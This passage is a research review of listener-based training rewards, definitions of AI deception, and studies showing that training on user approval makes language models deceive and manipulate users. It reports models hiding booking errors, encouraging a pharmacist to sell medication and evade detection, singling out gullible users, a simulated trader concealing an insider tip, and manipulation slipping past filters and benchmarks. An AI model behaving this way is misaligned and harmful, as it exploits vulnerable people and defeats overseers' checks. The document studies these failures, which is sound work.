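Training for correctness alone left readers sure of nearly every answer, so their calibration error was about equal to the share of wrong answers. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the first stage, which doesn't reward the model for anyone's beliefs. The listener-based reward in the second stage then cut the remaining error by about a third and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. For human readers, the 95% confidence intervals for calibration error after the first and second stages overlap slightly.

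The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On biomedical questions, simulated readers had a calibration error of 0.62 after training for correctness only and 0.34 after both stages, which still left them far too confident. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 was right more often than the trained Llama (78% of the time), but it left readers with a calibration error of 0.22, about twice Llama's.

The human test somewhat favoured the method. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew and take the text literally, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. They also dropped five of the fifteen readers, whose judgments agreed poorly with Claude's. The simulated reader had learned from Claude, so dropping these five probably made the remaining people look more like the simulated reader. The results support training on a reader's forecasts, but they provide little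 evidence about tone.

### Training on tone and detail

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues designed LACIE (listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence) to cover the cues that percentages leave out. They sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model. They prompted it for a sentence or two that reflected how confident it was and why.

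The researchers instructed another copy of Mistral-7B, acting as the listener, to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept or reject each answer based on its phrasing. They also replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, because the listener tended to accept answers it would have given. An answer counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

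Each answer was either correct or wrong, and the listener either accepted or rejected it. The researchers ranked the four outcomes as follows:

1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one (these two are tied).
2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They then paired answers to the same question and trained the model with direct preference optimization. This method makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The four outcomes can be paired in six ways. One pairing is a tie, so the researchers used only the other five, with 2,757 pairs of each kind, or 13,785 in total.

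This ranking is cruder than the log score because it depends only on which side of the cutoff the listener's probability falls. A correct answer that the listener accepts with probability 0.7 ranks the same as one it accepts with probability 0.99. Training on the ranking therefore teaches a model to sound sure or unsure, but does little to encourage it to convey finer differences in confidence.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, without using the listener. The table shows how the simulated listener responded to 1,000 new questions. "Separation" is how often the listener was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

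| Model and further training | Separation | Calibration error | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers that the listener accepted | Questions the model declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 76% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 52% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 55% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 0.57 | 0.19 | 55% | 40% | 13.2% |
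| Llama 3 8B, correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 63% | 64% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 70% | 37% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 35% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 40% | 32.8% |

Before training, the listener could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by how they sounded. Training for correctness helped a little, and adding the listener (LACIE) helped much more. LACIE's advantage was less consistent for instruction-trained models. On the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, LACIE and training for correctness gave almost the same separation (0.72 and 0.71) and calibration error (0.12 and 0.11), but the listener accepted 83% of correct answers after LACIE, compared with 56% after training for correctness.

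The models also learned to decline questions, although no training example showed this. Mistral-7B's accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%, but it was still right on about 60% of the questions it answered. The original model had been right on 33% of the questions the trained model declined and 62% of the rest. So the trained model was declining harder questions, though it also withheld some answers that would have been right.

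Some of what Mistral-7B learned carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A judge model rated 27% of the original model's answers truthful, compared with 39% after training for correctness and 55% after LACIE. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. Answers like "I don't know" generally count as uninformative, so declining to answer probably explains only part of the 28-point gain in truthfulness.

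The researchers also read 100 answers without knowing which model had written them. After LACIE training, the model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. One question asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the song "Gangsta's Paradise" (*Dangerous Minds*). The original model confidently named the wrong film. The trained model was also wrong, but it expressed little confidence in its answer.

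Training sometimes made correct answers more authoritative. Asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December", with a stated confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find this rude, but the ranking rewards it because a correct answer ranks higher if the listener accepts it.

### What human listeners accepted

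The simulated listener might have judged confidence differently from people, so the researchers repeated the test with five people. They chose 100 questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and presented answers from the original and the LACIE-trained version as a teammate's suggestions in a trivia game. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, and the researchers excluded cases where a participant already knew the answer to the question.

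| Answers from | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 31 | 32 | 6 | 79 |
| LACIE-trained Mistral-7B | 30 | 17 | 7 | 78 |

False acceptances fell by a statistically significant 47%, while people accepted almost as many correct answers as before. The remaining answers, wrong ones that people rejected, rose from 10 to 24. So people accepted about three quarters of the original model's wrong answers but only about two fifths of the trained model's.

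This is the most direct evidence that training against a simulated listener can help real ones, but it comes from a small study of one model. The instructions gave participants a points scheme that ranked outcomes in the same order as training did, with a larger penalty for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a correct one. Participants' pay didn't depend on these points, but the instructions may have made them more responsive to hedging than ordinary users would be.

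### Beliefs formed over a conversation

A conversation can leave a listener badly misled even if no single reply misleads them much. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this with pairs of language models. One played a speaker with something to gain, such as a seller who wants a buyer to attend a house showing, and the other played a trusting listener. The house had five possible features, such as a garage or a quiet neighbourhood, and the seller knew which it had. A language model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature throughout the conversation.

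They call their measure belief misalignment:

(mistaken beliefs at the end − mistaken beliefs at the start) / number of the speaker's turns

Belief misalignment is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth and negative if closer. In one example, a buyer starts out wrong about two features, talks to an honest seller and ends up right about all five. Over three turns, belief misalignment is −2/3. An older measure, deceptive regret, averages the changes in the buyer's beliefs regardless of direction, so the honest seller gets a high deception score for telling the buyer so much.

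The seller knows the facts, so leaving the buyer right about everything always gives the lowest score. Counting mistakes therefore does no harm here, even though it isn't a proper scoring rule. If developers used the same measure to train a model on questions it was unsure about, the measure would favour exaggeration, as the plain distance did in the diagnosis example.

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for deceptive regret, 0.67 for a count of replies that a language model judged deceptive, and 0.61 for a count of false statements. With so few conversations, the lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance, but the two measures based on the listener's beliefs did better than those based only on the speaker's words.

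But the estimates of those beliefs can be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a charity worker repeatedly tells a donor about real plans for a community kitchen in Kenya. The conversation still gets a high score for deception, partly because the donor supposedly ends up not believing in the kitchen.

The paper's two deception rates are also easy to misread because they measure different things. It reports deception in about 26% of turns when models had no instruction to deceive, and "a rate of 43%" for models trained with RLHF. The 26% matches the average share of replies that a language model judged deceptive. On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues describe the 43% as a distance from the truth, and it matches the average belief misalignment after they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

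For house showings, the scores ranged from roughly −1 to 0.5 before rescaling. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67. A score of 0.43 would then mean that the buyer ended up closer to the truth than before, but not as close as with an honest seller.

The scores are still useful for comparing models on the same task. After instruction training, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 on house showings and fell from 0.52 to 0.33 on nutrition advice. Telling models to be honest didn't reliably lower their scores. In one set of tests on house showings, it lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised the instruction-trained Llama 70B's from 0.68 to 0.75. Telling the same Llama model to lie lowered its score to 0.47. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, but the result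 may also mean that the measure is noisy.

They then used belief misalignment as a reward. Reinforcement learning on whole house-showing conversations lowered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.42 to 0.11, a 74% reduction. Their headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to Meta's instruction-trained version of the model, which scored 0.49.

That run rewarded the seller only for low belief misalignment, not for persuading the buyer to come, and its task success fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Honesty would be expected to reduce success somewhat, because the researchers designed the houses not to match everything the buyer wanted. But ordinary training on a filtered set of conversations lowered belief misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task success. The test also used simulated buyers and the same measure used as the reward, so people might find the trained seller less honest than its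 score suggests.

### Later work on listener-based rewards

The 2024 experiments used models now far behind the best, but researchers have since built listener-based rewards for several other tasks. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two images people would prefer. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model, the listener, is not trained. It reads the reasoning without the final answer and assigns a probability p to the image that people actually preferred. Half of the accuracy reward comes from the first model's answer, and the other half comes from the listener through the term max(0, p − 0.5).

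On images from newer generators than those in the training data, adding the listener raised accuracy from 72% to 76%. On ImageReward, a standard benchmark, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 67.4%. The share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. Training with a listener also seems to have made the answer depend more on the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the model trained with a listener, but didn't fall for the one trained without.

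This reward depends on the truth but lacks the log score's guarantee. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of having picked the right image. If its reasoning leaves the listener 60% confident in that image, the listener term averages 0.06. If the reasoning leaves the listener certain, the term averages 0.3. The model therefore does best by being as persuasive as possible about whichever image seems more likely. That may be acceptable when the aim is to choose an image, but the same formula would encourage overconfidence in a medical assistant.

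*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives several listeners a shortened version of the speaker's reasoning. The basic reward depends on how well their results match, not on correctness, so on its own it could favour reasoning that listeners follow easily to a wrong answer. A second version of the reward adds correctness, and the researchers also train separately for accuracy and merge the result back into the speaker. Reasoning that exploits one model's quirks is less likely to satisfy several listeners than one, although models with similar training may share the same blind spots.

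Other researchers have looked for signs of understanding that appear before the listener answers. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker to refer to things in images, using estimates of where a listener would look as the description unfolds. Each word or word fragment can therefore get its own reward, whereas Band and colleagues score a whole paragraph at once. Accuracy is also easy to define in this task, because the listener either identifies the right thing or doesn't.

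*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares ways of rewarding calibrated confidence and cites LACIE among earlier methods. Rewarding a model's own confidence takes fewer resources than a listener-based reward because it needs no listener. The listener is worth the extra resources only if it catches what those rewards miss. The best evidence so far that it does is LACIE's human test, in which false acceptances fell from 32 to 17.

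## Whether the trained behaviour counts as deception

The dispute over approval and accuracy rewards is partly about what "deception" means. Some definitions require the speaker to intend to deceive, while for others a regular pattern of causing false beliefs is enough.

Four invented cases show where the definitions disagree. In each one the user likes the answer, so an approval reward would reinforce it.

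- The failed booking: an assistant tries to book a restaurant table, receives an error message and tells the user that the table is booked.
- The unrecognized falsehood: a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, and nothing it has learned indicates that the year is wrong.
- The invented anecdote: a model correctly names the film that featured a song, and adds that it remembers hearing the song at the cinema. The user becomes more confident in the answer.
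- The misleading truth: a user asks whether a hotel is quiet. The model replies that every room has double glazing and that guests praise the beds. Both statements are true, but the hotel is next to a nightclub.

### Definitions that require intention

Under the traditional philosophical definition, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and knows or believes that it is false. The dictionary definition requires only causing someone to believe what is false, which many philosophers find too broad, as James Mahon explains in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and says so to Paul, who believes her. She has deceived him by the dictionary definition but not by the traditional one, because she believed what she told him.

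Philosophers have amended this definition in several ways. One of Thomas Carson's versions requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. Mahon's own version adds that the deceiver must work by producing evidence, so drugging someone into a false belief isn't deception. Chisholm and Feehan drop the requirement of intention. For them, a person deceives by causing or letting someone gain or keep a false belief, or lose or miss a true one. On this account Steffi does deceive Paul.

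On the most widely accepted definition, lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but deceiving doesn't. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes that she hasn't seen her ex-boyfriend, she has deceived him.

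To apply such definitions to a language model, researchers have to decide what would count as its beliefs and intentions. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed definitions that refer only to behaviour, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and test in small games. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if three conditions hold:

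1. The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
2. The listener believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The speaker does not believe the claim.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

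In one of the games, for example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits it, which is defending when strong and retreating when weak. If the opponent attacks whenever the signaller retreats but never when it defends, always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average and honest signalling earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the best policy is to defend even when weak.

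A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, honest signalling would earn 3 points and always defending would earn 2.9, so the signaller intends to prevent the attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

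The same reasoning applies to an assistant that reports every booking as successful, whatever the booking system returned. Its report doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeded, so it doesn't believe the report, even if nothing inside it represents the booking as having failed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with early attempts to teach apes language, applies a stricter standard, requiring a deceiver to hold an accurate private representation of the facts while misleading someone else.

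Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the test for intention to separate goals and means from side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. An agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal. If a model aims for approval and can get it only by making the user falsely believe that the table is booked, it intends that belief too.

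Ward and colleagues prove that intentions inferred from an agent's behaviour match those in its own model of the world if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Language models probably don't satisfy these conditions in general, so their behaviour can provide evidence of their intentions but not proof.

### Definitions based on effects

*AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs for an outcome other than truth. This definition avoids the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and goals. The false beliefs must form a regular pattern, which excludes isolated mistakes, and the pattern must come from optimizing for that other outcome, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text. Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some models have beliefs and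 goals, but they argue that the risks are similar either way, and that even a model that only plays roles can learn to play deceptive ones.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) objects that behavioural definitions don't consistently separate deception from error and give researchers no guidance on which internal signs of deception to look for.

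A 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, also titled *AI Deception*, takes its definition from research on animal signals. A message is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, if the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and if that belief differs from the sender's. The definition is meant to avoid assumptions about what goes on inside a model, but its last condition refers to the sender's belief and compares the receiver's belief with that rather than with the truth.

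*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) offers another way to separate deception from error without mentioning intention. On this account, a behaviour or trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, which for biological traits is the effect that natural selection favoured. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. They surely don't intend to deceive, but the flashes persist because they mislead males. A capuchin monkey that mistakenly gives an alarm call also causes a false belief, but this is an error rather than deception, since alarm calls persist because they often carry real information about predators.

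Training is also a form of selection, so this account extends naturally to models. Philosophers already use functions that come from a system's causal history to explain what the internal states of AI models represent. This approach is disputed, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative.

### The four cases under each definition

The table shows whether each case is deception about its main claim: that the restaurant table is booked, that the treaty dates from a certain year, that the song is in the film, or that the hotel is quiet.

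| Definition | Failed booking | Unrecognized falsehood | Invented anecdote | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | If the model intends the false belief and doesn't share it | No | No | If the model intends the false belief and doesn't share it |
| Three conditions on behaviour | If the model intends the user's decision | No | No | If the model intends the user's decision |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
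| Park and colleagues | If it is part of a pattern | If it is part of a pattern | No | If it is part of a pattern |
| Chen and colleagues | If the model benefits | No, by the formal conditions | Only if the model is less sure than the user | If the model benefits |
| Artiga and Paternotte | If training kept the behaviour because it misleads | If training kept the behaviour because it misleads | No | If training kept the behaviour because it misleads |

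The true but misleading answer about the hotel is deception under the same definitions as the false claim that the table is booked, since none of them requires a false statement. A rule against writing false sentences would stop the model from making the claim about the table but would allow the answer about the hotel.

The definitions disagree most about falsehoods that the model doesn't recognize as false. A model that sincerely gives the wrong year isn't deceiving anyone under the intentional definitions. Park and colleagues do count as deception the common misconceptions that models repeat because training rewarded them for imitating human text. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes further and counts any output that reliably misleads people, even if the only cause is that the model is wrong about the world.

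Chen and colleagues' survey gives conflicting answers. If the model and the user both believe the wrong year, their beliefs match, so the survey's formal definition of deception doesn't apply. But the survey lists three signs that a fabricated answer has become deception. The answer becomes more likely as it benefits the model more, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. A falsehood reinforced by approval training could show all three signs, even if the model had come to believe it.

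It can also be hard to tell whether a model recognizes a falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Attributing beliefs is harder with language models than with people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and because models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model gives a different year after reading a document, it may have learned something or may be playing a role.

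*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. One of the paper's tests compares a model's answer to a question with its later answer to a simpler question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the later answer shows what the model favours after reading the simpler question, which may not be what it favoured before.

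Shkolnikov asked two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options. Every run had the same text up to that final question, so no run could have contained its own hidden choice. When the instructions stated the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. A later answer can therefore report something already in the model's context or be made up on the spot.

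### Why the invented anecdote escapes

The user who hears about the cinema ends up with a true belief about the film, so they haven't been deceived about it. They may also believe that the model went to the cinema, and an investigator who checked for that belief could find deception. On the traditional definition of lying, the anecdote would be a lie if the model didn't believe it and intended the user to believe it. But measures of listeners' beliefs usually track facts chosen in advance. Belief misalignment, for example, would miss the anecdote unless those facts included where the model had been. A user who knows that language models don't go to the cinema might still find the extra detail persuasive, without forming any false belief.

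In the earlier diagnosis example, a model that is 60% sure leaves the patient 95% sure. If deception is defined as causing false beliefs, whether this conversation counts as deceptive depends on luck. It would be deceptive if the diagnosis were wrong and honest if it were right, although the model used the same words and earned the same approval in both cases.

The measure of misinformation that Artiga and Paternotte take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms also distinguishes a right diagnosis from a wrong one. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a state's probability after the message to its probability before. The confident wording raises the patient's credence in the diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.95. If the diagnosis is right, the wording provides log₂(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.9 bits of information. If it is wrong, the patient's credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a change of about −3.3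 bits.

Chen and colleagues' condition on beliefs does not depend on luck in this way. The patient is more confident than the model in both conversations, so their beliefs differ whether or not the diagnosis is right. A squared-error reward also penalizes that gap on average. Both would therefore catch an invented anecdote that made users more confident than the model was.

Neither would catch an invented anecdote that raised the user's confidence only as far as the model's own. An accuracy reward could even encourage such anecdotes. If a model invented memories only when it was sure of its answer, users would be right to trust answers that included them, and their beliefs would be calibrated. The user would still be relying on evidence that doesn't exist, though someone who cares only about accurate belief might not object. The user could also be badly misled by another model that invented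 memories whenever they would make an answer more convincing.

A separate standard for evidence could rule out the anecdote regardless of what the user then believes. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues more generally that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people usually apply to each other.

### The training process and the finished model

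If approval training makes false beliefs more common because users like the answers that cause them, the model is deceiving people by Park and colleagues' definition. The claim that approval rewards exert the same optimization pressure as deception is then literally true. It doesn't follow that the model knows the truth or hides anything.

On the functional account, trained behaviour also literally counts as deception, but only if training kept it because it misleads. Hiding the error messages in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example is a clear case, because it can raise the rating only by misleading the rater. A confident style is harder to classify, because it also helps listeners accept correct answers. If training reinforced it mainly for that reason, a confident mistake would be more like the capuchin's false alarm.

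For Chen and colleagues, the claim also depends on what counts as a benefit to the model. During training, a higher reward could count. After training, a user's approval may no longer change the model, in which case the model benefits only if it has a goal that approval serves or if the definition includes gains such as continued use.

Under definitions that require intention, the claim of deception may be true only of the training process. If raters had approved equally of honest reports of failed bookings, training would not have favoured false ones, so the process behaves as if it intended to win approval. Ward and colleagues' method allows for this because it can treat the choice of a model's whole policy as a single decision. But the finished model passes the test for intention only if its own behaviour would change when honesty won equal approval. If an assistant learns that an honest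 report would satisfy the user just as well, admitting that the booking failed is evidence of intention, while still saying that the table is booked may be only a habit.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, similarly holds that even the capacity for deception requires an ability to produce false beliefs to achieve one's own goals. A habit of giving pleasing answers would not be enough to show that a model has this ability.

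Shkolnikov ran a similar test on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played an automated trader that had traded on a confidential tip about a merger, and was then asked whether non-public information had reached it before the announcement. In one version the manager receiving the report already knew about the tip, and in the other she knew only what was in the report. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when she didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

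Measuring preferences before the models answered avoided another source of error. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer to which they assign a lower probability. A separate test gave the models a factual record. When the sampling method allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these false answers came when the model preferred the true one. A single false report about a booking is therefore weak evidence of what a model prefers, let alone what it intends.

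The trading experiment suggests that finished models can be sensitive to whether a false answer would mislead someone, but it doesn't show that they devised the deception themselves. Shkolnikov found that the models favoured concealment much less when they were given only a goal and a reason to hide the tip than when they were also told to hide it. The difference was about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The experiment also doesn't show that approval training made the models sensitive to what the manager knew, since they could have learned this from human writing about people who conceal things. Testing that would require comparing models before and after approval training.

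## What models learn from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, compared models before and after training on approval. They studied ratings from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. Companies get these ratings for free, and training on them could make a model suit its users better. But it also gives the model more to exploit, because users often describe their lives and problems to the model they are rating, which paid raters usually don't.

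### Training on simulated thumbs

Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so language models played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model in training talks to simulated users for one or two exchanges.
2. Another language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
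4. Training makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

The fourth step used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains a model on individual answers labelled good or bad, so users don't have to compare pairs of answers.

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings across four settings.

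| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes an urge to gamble, steal, take drugs or the like | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, ignore the error or cast doubt on the trip |
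| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Anything the model wrote after the user had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, in which the model earns good ratings by exploiting the person who gives them instead of by helping.

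The booking setting is a conversational version of Lang and colleagues' hidden installation failure.

The starting model almost never behaved this way, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, and KTO finds new strategies only through random variation in the model's answers. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking up small changes to harmless answers that raise the rating. A slightly more encouraging answer scores slightly better and becomes more common, and the next round's variation starts from there. A strategy that would almost never appear in a single batch can therefore emerge if each small step towards it earns a higher rating.

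The same behaviours increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers spent less time tuning the training for these models, so they expect the results to understate what is possible.

### How the model learned whom to manipulate

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for booking, since nobody can see the error, but many people who ask a therapist for help would prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who rated sound advice highly.

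The model never saw the instructions that determined these ratings, but it did see notes about each user, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Encouraging a harmful urge earned high ratings only when the notes described a gameable user, so training reinforced it only in those cases. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

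Some invented ratings show why this policy earns the most reward. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 4, while other users give encouragement a 2 and sound advice an 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages gameable users and gives the rest sound advice | 8.02 |

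Targeting raises the average score by 0.1, but it adds 5 points to every conversation with a gameable user and doesn't lower the score in any other. If gameable users are rarer, the average gain is smaller but still positive. In a post about their results, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so even one user in 10,000 would be 50,000 people.

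To target gameable users, the model has to recognize them. With the invented ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only if a user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the likelihood that far. The notes in the experiment were a much clearer clue than most real users would provide.

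Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with gameable users making up half the population:

- When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them faster than before. The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible had made the model more careful at first.
- When there were no notes and the users' messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed it in a two-turn conversation.
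- When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

So a model can learn to target people by an arbitrary trait, or by how they respond to the model. But these tests don't establish that it could pick out a 2% minority from faint clues, because mistakes reduce its reward much more when most users would punish them.

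### Why average scores missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. Training often barely changed the scores, even when all users were gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the starting model.

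The test questions didn't include the user traits that triggered the harmful behaviour. Including them in proportion to how common they are wouldn't have helped much. If 2% of the test users were gameable and the model gave all of them harmful answers, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by only two percentage points.

A reader of the post asked what would happen if the tests included notes about a gameable user. The researchers expected much worse scores. They also thought a company could afford to test its model periodically with each user's stored memory, which would catch some, but probably not all, of the harmful behaviour.

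### Attempts to prevent it

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the therapy model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer even though it remained about as harmful to gameable users.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Depending on the version, they gave the judge a general instruction, written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In some versions, they also used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

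In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of training it removed almost all of the therapy ones. But among the answers mild enough to pass, the more encouraging ones had higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from this pattern to answers the judge would have removed. A dataset with no harmful examples can therefore still teach harmful behaviour if the ratings consistently favour answers slightly closer to harm. The judge might still be useful after training, since it could block most of these answers before users saw them.

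Filtering failed differently in the booking setting. The judge could see the tool's error message, and the judge's instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll described a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

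The user would eventually have discovered the false booking, but might never realize that the model had steered them away from the festival. The remark about subtitles may even be true. Filtering made lying less rewarding, but an honest error message still got a low rating. Any other way of avoiding that rating was still rewarded more than honesty if the judge missed it. Carroll compared this to a game of whack-a-mole in which the manipulation may get subtler each time.

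Someone in the audience asked whether a model could identify users who are easy to game, so that developers could leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the trained model's written reasoning. Excluding those ratings would help less with weaknesses that everyone shares, such as being unable to see whether a booking went through.

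### What the models wrote about their reasons

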